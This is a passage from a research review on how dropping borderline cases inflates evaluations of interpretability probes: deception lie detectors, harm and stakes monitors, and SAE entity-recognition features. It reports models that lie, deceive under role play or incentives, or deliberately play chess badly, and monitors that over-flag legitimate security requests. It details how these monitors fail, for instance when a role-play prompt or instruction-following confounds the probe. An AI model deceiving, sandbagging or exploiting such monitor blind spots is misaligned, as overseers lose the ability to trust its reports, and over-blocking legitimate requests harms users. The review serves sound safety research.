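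Hopkins and colleagues used fine-tuned models as lie detectors, not activation probes. They trained a small set of added weights in Gemma-3 models so that, after reading a transcript, the model would correctly say whether it had lied. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on both halves. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the new types, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

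This gap does not measure how much filtering inflated the scores, because the judge relabelled both the new types and the trained ones, and Hopkins and colleagues offer three other explanations. First, a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer, in which case no training could teach it to report it. Second, some of the labelled lies may be reflexes. Third, a role-play prompt may have changed the model's beliefs, in which case the label is wrong and the detector learns to spot the change of context.

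On any of these accounts, a detector can score well by learning to recognize one setting. The transfer results are consistent with this. A detector trained on models that denied having a particular ability also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly, but training on factual lies did not help with role play. Combining more lie types in training did not eliminate this problem.

### Probes trained on opposite instructions

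Many deception probes avoid disputed labels by taking the label from the prompt. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the instruction-pair method, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced. The researcher tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one prompt and a deceptive person in the other, and writes the same statement as the model's reply to both, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal". The researcher then trains a logistic regression on the model's activations to distinguish the two prompts, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. No example falls between the two instructions, and the model never chooses whether to deceive.

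Natarajan and colleagues tested such probes on ten datasets of responses that Gemma 2 9B wrote. With the standard pair of instructions, AUROC averaged 0.689. On MASK questions about known facts it was 0.374, so the probe usually gave honest answers the higher deception score. They then wrote instruction pairs for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797 on average and 0.697 on the MASK questions. They chose these probes using the same data they scored them on, which inflates the figures. When they split each dataset in two, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other only 45% of the time.

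Probes trained on part of a test dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest of it in nine of the ten cases. The instruction-pair results suggest that much of this near-perfect separation of the labels is specific to the dataset.

The standard probe made its mistakes on unclear cases. It flagged harmless fiction as deceptive, as well as a truthful answer from a model told to play a Boeing spokesperson, protect the company and play down problems. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when a role calls for lying.

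*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares instructed deception with responses in which Llama-3.1-70B deceived because the scenario gave it an incentive. A judge model labelled and filtered these spontaneous responses. On 120 responses that Luikham labelled by hand, the judge's labels matched 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission. The judge sometimes labelled a response as an omission even though the user had received every detail they needed.

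| Probe trained on | AUROC on instructed deception | AUROC on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous deception | 0.999 | 0.981 |

The probe trained on spontaneous deception, the less clear-cut data, transferred better. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or that its noisier labels kept the probe from relying on features specific to one setting. The drop from 1.000 to 0.918 also understates how poorly a probe trained on instructed examples can transfer. When Luikham trained probes to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart, the one trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

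A score below chance, like the 0.374 on MASK, can occur even when a model still encodes the truth in a form that a probe can read, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows. In a small game, a model receives a secret 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true value and the answer the game calls for are the same in ally rounds and opposite in rival rounds, so a probe trained only on ally rounds could be tracking either. For a Gemma-2-9B model that lied in every rival round tested, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on the true value, and a probe trained on both kinds of round scored 1.000.

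The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the secret value, so the probe may have read a copy of it. The game still shows that training only on compliant cases cannot settle whether a probe tracks the truth or the expected answer, because the two never differ in those cases. A lie detector needs examples where they do.

### True answers that mislead

A model asked what a hippopotamus eats could reply that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. The reply is true, but a listener may conclude that hippos eat meat. A dataset of true and false statements has no category for replies that are true but misleading.

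*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) added misleading answers that are not false. Berger wrote a question for each of 105 of Azaria and Mitchell's statements, with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer of this kind, then dropped eight items that seemed unsuitable for the task, leaving 97. Berger then trained truth probes on the remaining true and false statements and counted how often they classified each kind of answer as false. Berger presented statements on their own for the "plain" probes and as replies to questions for the "dialogue" probes.

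| Model and probe | Lies flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama, dialogue | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Mistral, plain | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral, dialogue | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |
| Gemma, plain | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma, dialogue | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |

The plain probes detected far fewer misleading truths than lies. The plain Llama probe would have a recall of 83.5% on a test with only lies and honest answers, but about 69% if half of the deceptive answers were misleading truths.

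When the probes were trained on dialogues, the share of misleading answers they flagged rose by 17 to 26 percentage points, although the training data still contained only true and false statements. Berger thinks the dialogue probes may partly detect deceptiveness. They may also be detecting irrelevance, since the reply about predators doesn't answer the question. Testing the probes on honest but irrelevant answers would distinguish the two explanations.

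Berger wrote the answers and fed them to the models, so no model was deceiving anyone in the probe test. In a separate experiment, the models chose among the three answers. When told to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma picked the misleading answer for 74 of the 97 questions, Llama for 67 and Mistral for 22. Berger acknowledges that even these choices may be reflexes or role play.

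### Models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues tried to be as certain as possible of what a model believed when it lied. They trained 13 models to keep a secret, for example that the user is female. Such a model writes in its reasoning that it knows the user's gender and will deny knowing it, then denies it in its answer. Cooney and colleagues removed every response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

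The training data included such reasoning, so a model might have learned to write it without holding the belief. To check, Cooney and colleagues gave the models new tasks where the secret was relevant, such as translating a user's sentence into French, where word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on the belief in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on the newer Qwen 3.6. Not every task required the belief, so even a model that fully held it would score below 100%.

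For comparison, they used ordinary prompted lies, in which a system prompt gave the model a reason or an instruction to answer trivia questions falsely. They kept only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, with chance at 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, verified secrets | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, verified secrets |
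|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Scores were lower with stricter filtering here because the researchers also changed the kind of lie and how the models had learned to tell it. To separate these causes, they tested an untrained model that received the gender secret in its prompt. The instruction-pair probe and the classifier still scored close to chance, so the kind of lie alone was enough to make them fail. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on this model, so its decline probably comes from the training.

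The choice of threshold also explains part of the decline. The instruction-pair probe still ranked lies above honest answers in three out of four pairs, but it did hardly better than guessing at the threshold Cooney and colleagues chose, which was set to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot responses. They also found a separate threshold error in the code Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released for the original probe. Correcting it cut recall on a role-play dataset from 96% to 73.2% at the same nominal false-positive rate of 1%.

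A fourth detector, a judge model that reads the reasoning, reached 0.82 on the verified secrets. Cooney and colleagues attribute this score partly to their having removed responses whose reasoning gave no sign of the secret. Removing them made the labels more reliable for testing probes, but it also left mainly cases in which the judge could find evidence of the secret in the reasoning.

### Testing probes on role play

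von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, added role play to the test data and settled the labels by definition. A model lies, on their definition, when it contradicts what it says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, even if the statement fits the character it is playing. They justify this on safety grounds, because a user hears the same falsehood either way.

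The researchers gave three models 15 characters whose beliefs conflict with the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter. They asked yes-or-no questions and kept only those that all three models answered correctly as assistants and clearly incorrectly in character. A judge model checked this first, and then one of the researchers reviewed every question. The final dataset has 8,916 responses. These filters removed half-hearted role play, so the dataset adds a disputed kind of case but includes only its clearest examples.

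In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. Every false answer came from a character and every true one from the assistant, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second test, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the character's prompt. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B on these two tests and a third, described in the next paragraphs.

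| Probe trained on | Original prompts | Character's prompt for both | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-play stories with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
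| Facts plus orders to answer falsely (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Putting both answers after the same prompt made two of the earlier probes score below chance but hardly affected two others. The "did you lie?" probe did worst of those shown here, although it was the best of the three on Cooney and colleagues' verified secrets.

Whether an AUROC of 0.328 is a failure depends on which answers count as honest. If a flat-earther's honest answer is that the Earth is flat, every label flips, and the same probe scores give an AUROC of 1 − 0.328, or 0.672. The AUROC of the probe that reached 0.901 would fall to 0.099.

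The formatting test examines one possible reason for the failures. The model is told to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the test compares each probe's scores for the correct answer in round brackets, "(13)", and a wrong answer in square brackets, "[11]". All five earlier probes in the table scored below chance, which suggests that they partly track whether the model is following instructions. In most of their training data, the true answers also followed instructions.

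To break this link, von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts and on questions whose prompt demanded the wrong answer. It did best in every column, but they had designed its training data with this confound in mind, and they expect to find other confounds. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the formatting test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

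## Harmfulness and stakes probes: requests in the grey area

Whereas deception probes classify what a model writes, other probes flag harmful or risky requests it receives. Harm comes in degrees, and a request often leaves out facts needed to assess it, such as who is asking and why. McKenzie and colleagues built probes for a related property, the stakes of a conversation, meaning how much harm could follow from it. A question about chest pain is high-stakes even though the person asking means no harm. Their study is a good example to examine because they wrote down their exclusion rule.

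### A written exclusion rule

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on about 8,000 short texts written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o first invented pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, then wrote a message that someone might send in each. In one pair, the high-stakes situation is a coastal town discovering that a chemical plant is dumping waste in the sea, and the low-stakes one is a teacher noticing that students have lost interest in the school's composting project. GPT-4o then rated both the stakes of each text and its confidence in that rating from 1 to 10.

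McKenzie and colleagues put texts rated 1 to 3 in the low-stakes class and those rated 8 to 10 in the high-stakes class. They dropped everything rated 4 to 7, along with every text whose confidence rating was below 8. In one dropped text, the speaker argues for disclosing an error because honesty protects the group's integrity, but never says what the error was, and the stakes depend on that. Another describes journalists checking claims that organic farming has helped a local economy.

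They filtered the test data in the same way. It came from six existing datasets, including medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. After filtering, they balanced each test set so that half the texts were high-stakes. They give the confidence cut-off for the test data as 8 in one place and 6 in another, so it is unclear whether texts with a confidence of 6 or 7 were kept.

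McKenzie and colleagues do not report how many texts the rule removed, or how the probes score those texts. They drew roughly 1,000 to 4,000 texts at a time from each dataset and ended up with test sets of 86 to 2,984, but readers cannot work out the number removed by the rule from these figures, because balancing the classes also removed texts. The source datasets and the rating prompt are public, so another team could rate a fresh sample and count how many texts fall in the middle.

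### What an AUROC of 0.916 covers

The main probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 over the six test sets, which contained only texts that GPT-4o had rated clearly high or clearly low. The 43% recall at a 1% false-positive rate mentioned earlier comes from the same test sets.

In other respects the test was demanding. The probe was trained on short synthetic messages, while five of the six test sets contained human-written text. McKenzie and colleagues used two of these, the mental health posts and a multilingual set called Aya Redteaming, only for the final test. The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on new synthetic texts, so the published 0.916 already includes a drop that testing on synthetic data alone would not have revealed. A classifier based on word statistics did much worse on the same data, so alarming words alone do not explain the probe's success.

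They also wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand to look for weaknesses in the probe. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after they deleted the word "emergency". In one test set, the probe missed cases whose stakes depended on the setting, such as a routine request for a stock price at a company that trades on the answer.

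None of these tests measures how well the probe ranks texts rated 4 to 7. We don't know what share of texts the rule removed, but if it were a fifth of each class, the limits described earlier would put the probe's AUROC on all the texts between 0.77 and 0.92. The 1% false-positive rate also applies only to clearly low-stakes texts, and it would probably rise if borderline texts were included, as it did in the normal model.

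The filter also limits what two of the study's practical results show. In their summary, McKenzie and colleagues report that 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe will be used raised mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 examples raised it above 0.97. Those examples had also passed the filter. The probe learned about new subjects and styles from them, but the test could not show whether they helped with unclear cases.

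McKenzie and colleagues also tried sending the texts with probe scores nearest the median to a language model and averaging the two scores. This beat either method alone, except with the strongest language model they tested. But the texts the probe was unsure about in this experiment were ones that GPT-4o had rated as clear. In real use, many of the texts sent on would be hard for the language model to classify too.

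Texts that GPT-4o found clear were not always clear to people. Members of the team rated 20 texts from each test set, two people per text, and split the ratings into high and low at 5. The two raters agreed on about 78% of texts, and individual raters agreed with GPT-4o's label on 87%. On Aya Redteaming, the two raters agreed on only 58%, give or take 21 points. McKenzie and colleagues call judgements of stakes on this dataset "particularly fuzzy". Many of its prompts require cultural knowledge. One asks for a funny story about sati, the historical practice of burning a widow on her husband's funeral pyre.

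The filter evidently left in some texts that people find doubtful. Using 5 as the cutoff for the ratings probably caused part of the disagreement, since the two raters differed by 1.7 points on average. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.90 on Aya Redteaming, where people agreed with GPT-4o's labels only 75% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that a probe trained and tested on GPT-4o's labels may have learned GPT-4o's notion of high stakes.

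### Keeping every score and cutting once

Researchers can also keep every rating and divide the scale at a single point. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) did this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. Emergent misalignment happens when further training on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. The researchers trained six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on different harmful datasets and asked each version 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics. GPT-4o mini rated the responses from 1 (fully harmless) to 5 (highly harmful). For the probes, the researchers counted responses rated 3 or more as harmful and the rest as harmless.

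The probes' AUROC ranged from about 0.75 to 0.95, depending on the model and layer. These figures include comparisons that a rule like McKenzie and colleagues' would remove, such as a response with minor problems (rated 2) against one with clear but limited harm (rated 3). The gap between these figures and 0.916 does not measure the effect of filtering, because the two studies used different models, data and raters and measured different properties. The range also includes layers that nobody would choose for a monitor.

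A single cut keeps the middle ratings in the data, but researchers still have to decide which side of the cut to put them on. Weckauff and colleagues label a response rated 3 as harmful when they train the probe, but count only ratings of 4 and 5 when they report how often each model gave harmful responses. They also use the cut at 3 to compute the difference-in-means direction for harmful behaviour, so moving it would change that direction. Because they kept all the ratings, they could repeat the analysis at another cut or calculate AUROC separately for each pair of ratings.

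### Benchmarks of harmless requests that look harmful

Some benchmarks collect requests that a crude filter would misjudge. XSTest includes 250 harmless requests with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program. OR-Bench collects harmless requests that safety-trained models tend to refuse, and *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a source of difficult harmless prompts. Most people would easily label the Python question harmless because only its wording is borderline, so it can reveal false alarms without disagreement over the label.

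In *PluriHarms* (2026), by contrast, the labels themselves are in doubt. One hundred people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. They disagreed most about prompts designed to have a medium to fairly high level of harm. One contested prompt asks what the academic literature documents about objects used in self-harm, which some people may see as a research question and others as a danger.

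Results for probes on XSTest vary widely. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained linear-style probes on the last token's activation to separate standard sets of harmful requests from ordinary instructions and questions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but they wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless requests as harmful.

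Another of their experiments suggests a reason. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". One probe on Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified 99.5% of requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of blatantly harmful requests, but only 21% of the innocent versions. When GPT-4o rephrased those versions without changing their meaning, the figure rose to 96%.

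The probe had apparently learned how harmful requests are usually phrased. The ordinary instructions and harmful requests in its contrast set came from different datasets with different styles, so it could largely tell them apart by phrasing alone. Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases also scored above 95% on most of the same combinations of datasets.

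### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) found almost no false alarms on XSTest but a great many on another kind of harmless request. For each of five models, Schwarz computed a difference-in-means direction from 100 AdvBench requests and 100 everyday instructions, then set the threshold low enough to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests.

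Schwarz then tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests written by language models. Both requests in a pair have the same topic and similar phrasing, but one asks for help with something harmful and the other with legitimate work. For example, one might involve deploying malware and the other analysing it during an authorised investigation.

| Model | AUROC, AdvBench against XSTest | AUROC, matched requests | Harmful matched requests caught | Harmless matched requests blocked | Harmless XSTest requests blocked |
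|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% | 99% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94% | 81% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94% | 69% | 0% |

(The Llama model and the smaller Qwen model were versions that others had altered to refuse less.)

These probes blocked most of the legitimate requests in the pairs, yet with the same thresholds they would have seemed nearly perfect to a researcher who took difficult cases only from XSTest. Good results on a benchmark of alarming words are therefore weak evidence of how a probe will handle requests that really do concern a dangerous topic. The results on XSTest also depend on how researchers build the probe, since Wang and colleagues' probes raised many false alarms there.

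The probes still did better than chance on the matched requests. In the Llama model, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 58 of the 70 pairs. But nearly all the requests on dangerous topics scored above the threshold, including 69 of the 70 harmless ones. Schwarz also chose a threshold using some of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The average of the two error rates (missed harmful requests and blocked harmless ones) still ranged from 23% to 33% across the five models.

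Logistic regression and two nonlinear methods, trained on the same 200 requests, made the opposite mistake. They blocked at most 21% of the harmless matched requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Changing the training data helped more. In the three models tested, classifiers trained on some of the pairs had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on the others, and 0.93 to 0.98 on two further collections of pairs. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but contrasting blatantly harmful requests with everyday instructions was a poor way to find it. Some of the improvement may come from wording, because a classifier that used only the words in the requests had an AUROC of 0.955 after training on pairs. The language models that wrote the pairs may have phrased harmful and harmless requests differently.

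These requests are close to the boundary, but Schwarz accepted only pairs whose labels seemed clear. A judge model later contradicted at least one label in 18 of the 450 pairs across all four collections. Removing those 18 pairs changed AUROC by at most 0.023. This directly measures the effect of dropping disputed items, which was small, at least in data that already had few of them.

### False alarms in production

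Kramár and colleagues included difficult harmless requests in both the training and test data for the cyberattack probes that informed Gemini's monitoring. Some are questions about how a past security breach happened, or requests to check code for weaknesses. Others are longer conversations that resemble gradual attempts to get help with an attack but never become malicious. The table shows error rates for three probes and for two Gemini models prompted to do the same job.

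| Classifier | Ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security requests flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Short attack requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe selected for further tests | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| Probe designed by automated search | 0.1% | 5.4% | 6.6% | 9.7% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 8.6% |
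| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 16.0% |

The selected probe flagged harmless security requests almost ten times as often as ordinary ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged twice as many of the security requests as the probe did, so the problem is not limited to probes. All the published percentages in the column for conversations are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had only about 61 conversations. Small differences in that column therefore mean little.

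Kramár and colleagues consider some of these false alarms an acceptable tradeoff. When choosing thresholds, they gave false alarms on ordinary requests 25 times the weight of those on security look-alikes. In practice, the look-alikes had no influence on the thresholds, because the data they used to choose thresholds contained no look-alikes.

How often such a probe flags harmless requests depends on what users ask. If 1% of harmless requests are security look-alikes, the selected probe flags about 0.8% of all harmless requests. If half are, as might happen on a service for security engineers, it flags about 3.7%. An average over general traffic would understate the rate for the users most likely to be flagged.

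A threshold can also fail on real traffic that nobody has selected for difficulty. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. A linear probe on Llama-2 then flagged 19.8% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, a dataset of prompts from real users. A quarter of the probe's harmless training examples had come from OR-Bench, so including difficult examples in training did not prevent the problem. The threshold was based on only 200 Dolly prompts, but the resulting sampling error is far too small to explain a fourfold excess. Real users' prompts differ from curated instructions in many ways, so borderline requests may account for only part of the gap.

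A false alarm matters less if it only triggers a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that Anthropic ran on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to January 2026. A linear probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the full system refused 0.05%, so the larger classifier cleared about 99% of what the probe had flagged. Even if every refusal was a mistake, the system wrongly refused one query in 2,000.

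Researchers need labelled requests to measure how many harmful ones a model answered, because a low refusal rate does not show this. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.91 caught 67% of the harmful requests that the model refused but only 21% of those it answered, at a 1% false-positive rate.

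## Finding and explaining features from the clearest examples

Researchers also leave out borderline cases when they choose SAE features. Ferrando and colleagues used names that were either known or unknown to a model to pick two features out of many thousands, one for each group. They left out partly known names.

### How two features were chosen

Ferrando and colleagues collected 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had two Gemma 2 models complete statements about each entity, such as one naming a film's director. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got none right, which left out every entity with exactly one right answer.

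This rule is stricter for some types than for others. Players had three kinds of fact (birthplace, birth date and teams) but films had six, so a film could count as known even if the model got most of its facts wrong.

A single right answer can be a lucky guess. Suppose a model has never encountered a song but has a 20% chance of guessing each of four facts about it. It will get none right 41% of the time, one right 41% of the time, and two or more right 18% of the time. Dropping songs with one right answer removes many lucky guesses, but the 18% with two or more would still be labelled "known". Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also the opposite one, where a model knows an entity but not the facts they asked about. They aimed for a reasonable separation rather than perfect labels. Their tables don't include the number of entities they discarded.

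They then ran the model on the remaining names and recorded which features were active (above zero) at each name's last token. For each entity type, a feature's separation score is the share of known names that activate it minus the share of unknown names that do. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types and chose the top one. A feature that scores 0.9 on players, films and cities but 0.2 on songs therefore ranks below one that scores 0.5 on all four. They found the "unknown entity" feature the same way, with the subtraction reversed. They excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best scores rose through the early layers of the smaller model and levelled off around layer 9.

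In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) measured how well the two chosen features separate 800 held-out entities that had passed the same exclusion rule. The known-entity feature had an average AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity feature had 0.745.

Ferrando and colleagues also tried the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. They selected these songs by date, not by the model's answers.

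| Share of new songs that activate | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| Unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The features differ in the expected direction, but in both Gemma models almost half of the new songs did not activate the unknown-entity feature. Some titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, and new songs often reuse familiar phrases.

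Another possible explanation for the features, that famous names are made of predictable tokens, is not enough on its own. Ferrando and colleagues compared the features' activity with the probability the model gave each token in a large collection of web text, and the correlation was never above 0.07.

### Steering with the two features

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. They added the unknown-entity direction, scaled to about twice the length of the activation, at the name's last token and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. The model then declined to answer almost every question. Adding the known-entity direction made it decline slightly less often, and editing the weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction made it decline much less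 often. To check whether adding any vector of that size would have the same effect, they repeated the steering with ten random features at the same layer and strength.

The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals. Answers to single questions were also sometimes erratic. When asked where a player called Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma 2 2B answered "Berlin, Germany" without steering. At a steering strength of 200, it answered that it had no access to such information. At 500, which is within the range used for the main test, it called Barnhorst a professional soccer player.

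Che and Li reproduced the main result on 400 questions about unknown entities, where steering raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. They then changed the feature only at the name's last token. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The share rose by 12 points when they used the value reached in the published steering, which was higher than any they had seen without steering.

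They also swapped the feature's value between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Copying the value from a question about an unknown entity into one about a known entity reproduced only 12% of the normal difference in how often the model declines to answer, and this too could be chance. The feature can clearly push the model towards declining, but there is little evidence that its natural values explain how the model usually behaves, even for entities at the two ends of the range.

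### What a partly known name could reveal

Comparing known names with unknown ones would give much the same result under several explanations of the features. A feature could be either on or off for each name, depending on whether the model recognizes it. Its value could instead rise with how much the model knows about the entity. Or it could track how often the name occurred in the training data, regardless of what the model learned about it.

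Partly known names could help to distinguish a switch from a graded signal. A switch would give each of these names either a high value or zero, while a graded signal would give them values in between. To test for a frequency effect, a researcher could compare common and rare names that the model knows equally well.

The researcher would have to look at individual names, because an on-off feature and a graded one can have the same average. If half of the partly known names activate an on-off feature, their average value is halfway between the two ends, as it might be for a graded signal. The separation score doesn't help, because it records only whether a feature is active. The SAE also sets small values to zero, which can make a graded signal look more like an on-off one.

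The most direct follow-up uses probes instead of SAE features. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared famous, obscure and invented names in four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model. Probes separated famous from obscure athletes almost perfectly. They also separated obscure athletes from invented ones with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.91, although the models could be expected to know almost nothing about either. A purely on-off recognition signal would give about 0.5 on this second comparison. The probes may have detected slight familiarity with the obscure athletes or something unusual about the invented names.

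In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka collected the names of 1,200 real people and cities across ten levels of popularity, measured by views of their Polish Wikipedia pages, and added 240 invented names. Brzezinka trained probes to separate the three most popular levels from the invented names, then used them to score every level. The table shows the rank correlation between score and popularity among real names, along with AUROCs from a separate test of real against invented names.

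| Model | AUROC, real against invented | Correlation with popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.86 | 0.11 |

The AUROCs are similar, but the probes behave very differently between the extremes. Scores rise across the whole range of popularity in Bielik and are nearly flat in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. A switch would produce a flat curve, but popularity on Polish Wikipedia may also be a poor guide to what these two models have read. Training on Polish text seems to matter. PLLuM 12B is a version of Mistral-NeMo trained further on Polish, and the original model's correlation was only 0.10.

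Frequency alone does not explain the scores. For Bielik 11B and Qwen3 14B, Brzezinka found that the scores still helped predict wrong answers after accounting for page views and entity type. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024), probes on a name's activations predicted how many questions about the named entity a model would answer correctly, while popularity correlated with that number at 0.32 at most. But activations also contain information about exposure. For models with more than two billion parameters, *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.90 for predicting whether an entity occurred in the training data.

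Famous subjects that a model gets wrong would make a particularly good test, because a feature for recognition should be active on many of these names, while a feature for reliable knowledge should not. Such subjects are not hard to find. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), LLaMA-3-8B hallucinated in 48% of the cases in the most popular group of subjects.

Che and Li came closest to testing Ferrando and colleagues' feature on partial familiarity. They asked the same questions using either an entity's common name or a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a video game. With the common name, the model was 11.2 points more accurate and the known-entity feature was more active. Copying the whole activation from the common-name question into the alias question recovered nearly all of the gain in accuracy, but copying only the feature's value recovered none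 of it. The feature responded to the more familiar name but did not carry the information that improved the answers.

It is still unclear what either feature does on the entities with one right answer. Finding out would take little work, since the models have already answered questions about those entities.

Some later studies use even clearer groups. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of score to names such as "Harry Potter" and computer-generated names such as "Jaime Vasquez". *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compares six ways of telling real entities from fake ones, one of which uses a single SAE feature.

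### Choosing the best of thousands

Researchers who search through thousands of features will find some that score well by luck. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features that are unrelated to recognition, and each is active on a random half of all names. If a researcher tests them on ten known and ten unknown names, each feature has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of scoring 0.8 or more, so about two of them will.

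Testing on held-out names solves this problem, because the two features that scored well by chance have an expected score of zero on new names. More data also helps. With 1,000 names in each group, the best of the 10,000 useless features would score only about 0.09.

Brzezinka measured the effect of a similar search, over layers instead of features. When the labels for 42 famous and 42 invented athletes were randomly shuffled, the best layer's probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model, in 5% of trials. The usual chance level of 0.5 is therefore too low a baseline for the best layer. When Brzezinka restored the correct labels, chose the layer on half of the names and tested it on the other half, the probes still reached 0.98 to 0.99.

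A held-out split cannot correct for the omission of borderline cases. For example, two features could be active on the following shares of names, with equal numbers of partly known and known names.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown names | 2% | 4% |
| Partly known names | 6% | 60% |
| Known names | 96% | 90% |
| Separation score, known against unknown | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Score, partly known and known against unknown | 0.49 | 0.71 |

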